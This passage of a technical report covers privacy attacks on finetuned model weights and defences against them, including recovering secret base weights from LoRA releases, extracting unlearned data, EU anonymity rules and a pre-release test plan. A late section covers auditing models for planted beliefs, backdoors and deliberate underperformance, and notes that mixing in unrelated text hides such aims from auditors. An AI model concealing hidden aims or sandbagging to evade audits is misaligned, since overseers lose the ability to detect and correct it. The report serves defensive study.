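Zhang and colleagues' SOFT changes the training text instead. After one pass over the original corpus, it computes the model's loss on every record and on a separate validation set. SOFT then paraphrases each record whose loss is below the validation average, because the model already predicts that record unusually well. It repeats this selection in each later pass. By default, SOFT leaves the first half of each selected record unchanged and paraphrases only the rest.

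Across six text sources and ten attacks on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, SOFT lowered the average TPR at 1% FPR from 36.0% to 2.9%. The strongest attack on web pages found 89.6% of the members without SOFT and 9.3% with it. This attack again did not use the true base.

An attacker who knows about SOFT can find more members. On scientific papers, a combined attack found 25.8% of members without SOFT and 3.3% with it. The attack found 14.9% when the attacker used SOFT's paraphrasing model to produce several versions of each candidate and combined their scores. That reversed more than half of SOFT's reduction, although the paper describes SOFT's performance as unaffected.

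The model is moderately less accurate with SOFT than with ordinary finetuning. Ordinary finetuning lowered its perplexity on the scientific papers from 12.26 to 9.78, and SOFT lowered it to 10.49, which is about 71% of the improvement.

The main tests paraphrased text with commercial models such as GPT-4. A hospital using these models would have to send its most exposed notes to another company, but it could run BART, an open model, on its own computers. On the scientific papers, the ten attacks found an average of 10.3% of members with BART and 1.5% with the commercial models, though Zhang and colleagues call the protection comparable.

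A good paraphrase also keeps the facts, so rewording "Mrs Hale has HIV" as "Mrs Hale is HIV-positive" still reveals her diagnosis. SOFT makes it harder to confirm that a particular document was in the corpus, but it isn't designed to hide what the document says about someone.

### Removing personal details and duplicates

Deleting names, addresses and phone numbers before training prevents the model from learning them from those passages, but it doesn't remove what the remaining text implies. Segal and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed deleted details from their context with high accuracy. A note without a name may still identify a patient through a rare disease, an unusual job and the date of an operation.

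Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues warn that honouring a request to delete someone's data from a released model can expose that data. Suppose a patient asks the hospital to delete their notes, and the hospital retrains the model without them and publishes the new version. Anyone who kept the old version can compare the two models, whose training data differ mainly in that patient's notes.

Deduplication reduces recitation, which rose steeply with repetition in Noor and colleagues' tests. Removing exact copies takes little compute, but it misses passages repeated with small changes, which are common in clinical notes. Deduplication also doesn't prevent membership inference, which can detect records that appear only once. A related measure, Goldfish Loss, leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the training loss, so the model is never trained to produce the complete text. Segal and colleagues describe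 it as effective against word-for-word copying but say it offers no formal guarantee.

The hospital could also continue training on public text after training on the notes. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried this with a planted phrase. The phrase's differential score (maximum 5) was 3.27 after training on a mixture of public text and the phrase, and fell to 0.26 after further training on public text alone. The test used a small, dated network, and a low score doesn't prove that the phrase is gone. Anyone with the hospital's weights can finetune them again, which brought back suppressed text in Liu and colleagues' tests.

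### Training on synthetic notes

The hospital can train a private model on the real notes, have it write artificial notes, and train the released model only on those. Text that Barbero and colleagues extracted from a model worked well as training data, so the artificial notes may too.

But the notes can include text that the model writing them copied from real records, and Ronaghi and colleagues' model did this in nearly every note. Their prompts named the patient, so generic prompts might produce less copied text. Any text still copied would end up in the public model's training data.

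If the hospital trains the private model with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers all the text the model generates and any model trained on that text. Differential privacy still reduces accuracy, and flaws in the artificial notes reduce it further. The artificial notes would also resemble the real ones in topic, format and common phrases, because that resemblance makes them useful.

### Keeping the weights or the base secret

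A hospital that offers its model only through a website or programming interface prevents outsiders from reading its weights and activations. It can also limit the probabilities they see. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested an interface that returns only the few most likely tokens at each step. When it returned fewer tokens, the phrases the attacker extracted were less similar to the private messages. This limit doesn't make the model less useful to people who need only its top suggestions.

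Attacks that need only generated text, such as prompting for a patient's notes or counting what the model writes, still work. An interface can slow these attacks by limiting the number of requests, but a single well-chosen prompt may expose a patient.

An organisation that publishes its weights might instead keep the base secret. This is realistic only if the base is its own unreleased model, because an outsider can test a release against well-known public bases. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that even an unreleased base's weights can be recovered if the organisation publishes several LoRA finetunes of it.

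With the adapters merged, each published matrix is $W'_i = W + M_i$, where $W$ is the same hidden base matrix every time and $M_i$ has a low rank. The method begins by guessing that $W$ is the average of the published matrices, then repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the current guess from each published matrix and use singular value decomposition to keep only the strongest $r$ parts of the result. These are the estimates of $M_i$.
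2. Subtract each estimate from its published matrix, and average the results to get a better guess at $W$.

The attacker doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks. Subtracting one release from another cancels the base and leaves $M_i - M_j$, whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. By comparing many pairs, Horwitz and colleagues found the correct ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations. The attacker can also use this subtraction to detect a release that came from a different base, because the difference then has full rank.

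The method recovered the weights of the language model Mistral-7B almost exactly. It needed twelve finetunes trained on example conversations, or eight trained on preferences between answers. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, five finetunes from a public marketplace were enough. Recovering Mistral's weights took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors and required no training data.

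Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against their method for recovering a secret base model from its LoRA finetunes, and they left recovery from fully finetuned models as a harder, open problem. An organisation that publishes only one finetune of a secret base is safe from this method, but each further LoRA release makes recovery easier. Keeping the base secret also doesn't prevent attacks that use only the finetuned model.

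### The protections compared

The drawbacks measured for differential privacy and SOFT in the tests above would vary with the model and the corpus. Dropout, LoRA and mixing in other data can supplement any of these measures but provide no privacy guarantee of their own.

| Protection | Kind of leak it reduces | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private finetuning | Membership and text of single records | Yes, for each record or patient, even with public weights; weak if $\varepsilon$ is large | Lower accuracy; from 67% more computing to 31 times the training time |
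| SCP-Δr | Text of records | Limited and per token; lost if the weights are public | Three models running at once; no open release |
| SOFT | Membership | None | Over a quarter of the perplexity improvement in one test; paraphrasing of private text |
| Removing personal details | Names, numbers and other direct identifiers | None | Careful checking; loss of some useful detail |
| Deduplication | Recitation of repeated text | None | Low for exact copies, higher for near copies |
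| Further training on public text | Recovery of phrases | None | More training; possible loss of what the notes taught |
| Synthetic notes | Membership and text of real records | Only if the model that writes them has one | A second model; less accurate training text |
| Restricted interface | Anything that requires weights, activations or full probabilities | None | No open release |
| Secret base | Comparisons with the base | None; several LoRA releases can reveal the base | An unreleased base model of one's own |

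## What this means for releasing safety-tuned and domain-tuned weights

A company that publishes a safety-tuned chat model faces the same attacks as the hospital but has different things to lose. Researchers have attacked models trained on real patients' records, but the evidence on safety data is mostly indirect, because it comes from models trained on planted facts or on large mixtures that are only partly safety examples.

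### What a safety corpus contains

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and follow its developer's rules. Some of the texts used in this training would do much more harm than others if they leaked.

| Material | What an outsider could learn | Possible harm | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with refusals | Which dangers the developer prepared for | Usually small, though the list also shows what the developer overlooked | Training questions recovered from OLMo 2, a general chat model |
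| Red-team transcripts, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | Methods that worked on an earlier model | Large if the methods still work on this model or others | The same OLMo 2 results |
| Planted test facts | The fact or trigger that a safety test relies on | The test becomes useless, because anyone can prepare a model for it | Models with planted facts and hidden beliefs |
| Policy text | The developer's exact rules and exceptions | Small if the rules are public; otherwise people can word requests to fit the exceptions | Instructions recovered from adapters trained on documents |

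Red-team transcripts need the most care. If the developer replaces each harmful answer with a refusal before training, a leaked example reveals the attack but not the harmful answer. However, some training methods use pairs of a better and a worse answer, and the worse one may be harmful. Shi and colleagues' attacks couldn't detect such pairs in OLMo 2, but those attacks didn't use the model's earlier version. Transcripts can also include messages from real users, which creates the same privacy risk as patients' notes.

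The evidence is direct only for planted facts. *Diff Mining* recovered words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs planted in one model. But much of that model's finetuning was meant to teach it those beliefs, so a single test fact among a million chat examples would probably be far harder to find.

### Why a faint topic trace doesn't protect single examples

Broad chat training left almost no readable topic in activation differences, yet OLMo 2 produced near copies of its training examples when researchers gave it only the opening of its chat format. These results are compatible because the two methods detect different effects of training. The activation difference on a text $x$ has two parts:

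$$\delta(x) = \bar\delta + r(x).$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average over ordinary texts, and $r(x)$ is the part specific to $x$. The Activation Difference Lens averages over 10,000 web pages, so it detects only $\bar\delta$. Chat training covers so many subjects that it adds little to $\bar\delta$. A memorised example mainly affects $r(x)$, and only on texts that resemble its opening. If it changes the activations on one page in 10,000, the average contains only a ten-thousandth of that change. The specific part $r(x)$ can be large when $x$ is the opening of a chat.

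A developer who runs only the lens and finds nothing has learned that the corpus has no dominant topic, but not whether the model will repeat a red-team transcript.

The OLMo results are also weaker evidence about safety data than they may seem. Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" for any collection that targets a particular skill, including mathematics and reasoning, and their main figures don't separate safety examples from the rest. Some of the near copies may also be imitation.

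How strong a trace safety training leaves probably depends on the other data used in finetuning. Refusals that a company mixes into a million varied conversations should leave a faint trace. But if a group finetunes a public chat model only on harmful requests and refusals, the dataset is narrow, and an outsider may be able to identify its subject easily. Revealing that a safety-tuned model was trained to refuse things does little harm. If nearly all the refusals concern one hazard, though, the trace could reveal which hazard worried the developer.

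### Removing data can expose it

Comparing two versions of a model is especially revealing when the developer has removed training data between them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to request erasure of their personal data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues warned that if a developer honours such a request by publishing a retrained model, this can expose the deleted data to anyone who kept the old one. Overwriting the old file doesn't solve this, because some users update slowly and others have made copies.

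If a hospital retrains its model without one patient's notes and releases the new version, it gives outsiders something they normally can't get: a nearly ideal reference model for testing whether those notes were in the original training data.

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured how much text this exposes under exact unlearning, in which the developer trains again without the unwanted data. They finetuned two pretrained models on each of three datasets, then removed 10% of the data and finetuned the original pretrained models again on the rest. The attacker knew the start of each deleted passage, usually its first half, and continued it with the formula from Contrastive Decoding Diffing, always choosing the highest-scoring token. The formula used the model from before unlearning as the finetuned model and the model from after unlearning as the base.

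The table shows the share of deleted passages for which the output contained every word of the true continuation in the right order.

| Deleted data | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama-2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biographies of invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
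| Biographies of invented authors | Llama-2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama-2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On simulated patient notes, where the attacker might know a patient's name, date of birth and visit date, the attack recovered 14% with the old version alone, 21% with both versions and nothing with the new version alone. Retraining therefore works against someone who has only the new version.

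The old version accounts for much of the leak, and for most of it in the Llama-2 tests. An outsider with the old version could also have compared it with the public base before the deletion. The main results don't include that attack, so they don't show how much the deletion itself added to the leak.

Changes to the new version gave little protection. Wu and colleagues added up to ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed, which made the attack only slightly less successful. Adding strong noise during retraining reduced extraction to about the level possible with the old version alone, but left the model barely better than it was before finetuning. No change to the new version can reduce the leak below what the old version alone reveals, because the outsider still has the old version.

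The amount of deleted data made little difference, so batching deletion requests would do little to hide the wording of the notes, though it might make it harder to tell who had asked. The effective time to protect patients is before the first release. If the hospital trains that version with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers comparisons between it and the retrained model, because the retrained model never saw the deleted notes.

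Safety developers more often try to make an existing model forget a dangerous subject without retraining it from scratch. Zhong and Raghunathan could detect questions about such subjects from the weight difference, and report steering a model to recover some of the "unlearned" information. If the earlier version is public, the unlearning protects very little because anyone can use that version instead. People can then mainly learn what the developer considered dangerous by comparing the two versions. If the earlier version is private, the developer should not release it or any other checkpoint from before the unlearning.

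### Medical, legal and company data

Domain-tuned models are usually trained on small, narrow collections with many repeated passages, the conditions in which the attacks worked best. Direct evidence from real medical records is mixed. A model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained to write whole notes copied heavily from its training notes, while models that Szep and colleagues trained to write only follow-up plans hardly became better at naming patients. Leakage may therefore depend more on what a model learns to write than on its field.

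The legal evidence is thinner. In Furukawa and Oprea's test on legal questions, finetuning barely improved the attacker's guesses about a person's city. A model finetuned on a law firm's contracts would probably leak standard clauses first, because they recur across contracts, while a price or a client's name may appear in only one. But confirming that a draft merger agreement was in the finetuning data could be enough to reveal a secret deal.

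Ilić and colleagues ran the closest test for company email, using the Enron messages. Their attack had a high AUC but confidently identified few members.

Harm to individuals and loss of a trade asset call for different tests and protections.

| | Harm to individuals | Loss of a trade asset |
|---|---|---|
| What has to leak | One person's name, diagnosis or presence in the corpus | Enough examples to train another model, or one valuable secret |
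| How to measure it | Members found at a very low FPR; correct personal details recovered | Performance of a model trained on the extracted text; secret facts recovered |
| Effect of differential privacy for each person | Limits it | Does little for patterns or facts that many records repeat |

A company that publishes its finetuned weights has already given competitors the model, but it can still lose the advantage of being the only one able to train other models on the data. A model trained on examples extracted from OLMo 2 did about as well as the original on several benchmarks. Barbero and colleagues also point out that a competitor who trains a model on another model's output may be training partly on that other model's original training data.

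Secrets repeated across many documents are the most exposed. A plan for an unannounced product, discussed in hundreds of internal documents, resembles the planted facts that researchers recovered from generated text, and deleting employees' names would not hide the plan.

### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so a publisher in Europe needs to know which of these its model contains. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the law across Europe, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities have to decide case by case whether it is.

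For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it must be insignificant for every person in its training data, and so must the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, even by accident. The assessment covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. A model designed to supply personal data from its training, such as an assistant that a hospital trained to answer questions about named patients, can't qualify.

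Authorities may expect more testing of a model released with open weights than of one that only employees can use. Filtering a model's output may not reduce the risk that someone extracts data from its weights. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covered.

The developer also has to document its work. If an authority can't confirm that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Other organisations that deploy a model containing personal data should check whether its developer trained it unlawfully, so a clinic that downloads the hospital's model could have legal duties of its own.

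The Opinion sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum TPR or privacy budget. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft in July, gives more detail on how to judge an attack. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment until 30 October.

Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. This does little to help a publisher of open weights, because anyone can download them, including neighbours, journalists and criminals. The draft also warns against assuming that nobody has a motive to identify people. A licence that forbids extraction isn't enough, because the EDPB treats contract terms only as a supplement to technical measures.

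The draft includes a comparison that a model developer can run to check whether an inference relies on one patient's data. Let $D$ be the original corpus and $D'$ the same corpus without that patient's notes. If an outsider can infer the patient's diagnosis from a model trained on $D$ but not from one trained on $D'$, the inference relies on the patient's data. If the inference works equally well from both models, it comes from general knowledge, as when a model guesses that a patient on a cancer ward receives chemotherapy. Differential privacy and the ideal membership test use the same comparison.

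An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person, but its result has to be reliable enough for someone to act on. In one of the draft's examples, an attacker infers employees' salaries and gets one right but can't tell which, so the attack doesn't count. This reasoning favours measuring membership inference at a very low false positive rate. Membership can also be revealing in itself, such as when it shows that a person belongs to a particular club.

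The draft recommends reassessing anonymous data periodically, because better attacks can turn it back into personal data. It also predicts that AI agents will make such attacks easier. A hospital that reassesses its published weights can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

The definition of personal data may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed revising it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that a February draft from the Council, which represents the member states, removed the revision. In April, the Council also left it out, in line with most delegations. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the privacy part of the package was still before the Council in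 June, and the latest text omitted the revision.

### Hiding traces also weakens audits

People who check models for hidden aims rely on the same comparisons as people who want to steal data, and they need the help. *Diff Mining* describes two auditing exercises. In one, teams searched for the 52 planted beliefs, and some failed after tens of hours of work. In the other, auditors tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks, and classified only one correctly. Comparing logits on ordinary text takes much less effort, and *Diff Mining* recommends it as one of the first steps in any audit.

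Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data to hide a confidential topic therefore also makes a hidden aim harder to find. Outsiders would struggle to tell a hospital protecting its patients from a developer concealing a backdoor.

Auditors may lose less than these tests suggest, because deliberately planted behaviours leave unusually strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training data of test models, to make them a more realistic test of auditing methods. Methods that work only on models trained without this added text would offer little protection against a real hidden aim anyway.

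For patients' records, there is little conflict between privacy and auditing. Auditors mostly look for behaviour learned from many examples, while patients need protection for details found only in their own notes. Differential privacy hides the individual notes but leaves the common pattern readable, and mixing in web text does roughly the opposite. If a hospital trains with differential privacy and states the topic of the data on its model card, auditors can check that statement against the model. However, differential privacy would make a hidden behaviour taught by only a few examples harder both to learn and to find.

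A company with trade secrets in its finetuning data wants to hide the recurring content that auditors need to see. It could give auditors the corpus and earlier versions under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust the auditors because it couldn't repeat their work.

### Testing a model before release

The hospital can test its own model better than any outsider, because it has the corpus and can check every result. It should test the exact files it plans to publish.

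1. **Prepare the data before training.** The hospital sets aside the complete notes of some randomly chosen patients. It has to split by patient, since notes about one person repeat each other. To measure an FPR of 0.1%, it needs thousands of these notes, because even 5,000 allow only five false alarms.

2. **Plant marker records.** These are notes about invented patients, each with a random eight-digit number. A random half go into the corpus and the rest stay out. With 50 guesses at each of 1,000 numbers, chance would produce about 0.0005 correct answers, so a single recovery is strong evidence of memory. Some markers should appear once and others 5, 10 or 20 times, to match the repetition of real details, which made a large difference in Noor and colleagues' tests.

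3. **Look for the topic and repeated facts.** Someone who hasn't seen the corpus compares logits on ordinary and medical text, then generates passages by contrastive decoding at several settings. A person who knows the answer can too easily see a clue in a vague word.

4. **Test membership.** The hospital compares the training notes with the notes it set aside, using plain loss, loss minus the base model's, EZ-MIA and the window vote. It should also look at which patients the attacks identify most confidently.

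5. **Try to extract text.** The prompts should include the usual opening of a note, a patient's name, and a note with one detail missing. The hospital runs the same prompts on the base model, and repeats the test with patients whose notes it set aside. Otherwise common names and lucky guesses will look like leaks.

6. **Add every earlier release.** The outsider may have old versions, adapters and checkpoints, so the hospital repeats the tests using each of these as the comparison model.

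The hospital has to choose how confident an outsider may become that a particular record was in the finetuning data. Suppose it decides that someone who starts out 10% sure should never become more than 50% sure after an attack flags the record. The odds may then rise from 1:9 to at most 1:1, so the attack's TPR can be at most 9 times its FPR. It may therefore find at most 9% of the members at an FPR of 1%, and at most 0.9% at an FPR of 0.1%. Llama-2 with LoRA would narrowly fail the limit at 1% FPR on WikiText, where EZ-MIA found 9.4% of the members, and would fail it badly on AG News, where EZ-MIA found 46.7%.

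| Test | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|
| Topic and generated passages | A person, product or fact that the organisation hasn't agreed to make public |
| Membership | A ratio of TPR to FPR above the chosen limit at either FPR |
| Marker records | Recovery of a marker repeated no more often than real personal details |
| Extraction | A real person's detail that neither the base model nor guessing explains |
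| Earlier releases | Any of these results when the attacker also has an older version |
| Safety corpus | A working attack method or a harmful answer from a red-team transcript |

A company with a safety corpus can use the same procedure by planting invented red-team transcripts, each with a random harmless phrase, and checking whether the model repeats the phrases.

If the model fails a test, the developer can remove duplicates, train for fewer passes, switch to LoRA or use differential privacy, then rerun all the tests. It should keep the failed version private, because publishing it alongside the corrected one would let outsiders compare the two. If the model passes, the developer should record who ran which attacks, when and with what results, as the EDPB advises. A pass doesn't cover attacks not yet invented. An organisation that can't accept that risk should publish only a model trained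 with a strong privacy guarantee, or keep the weights on its own servers.
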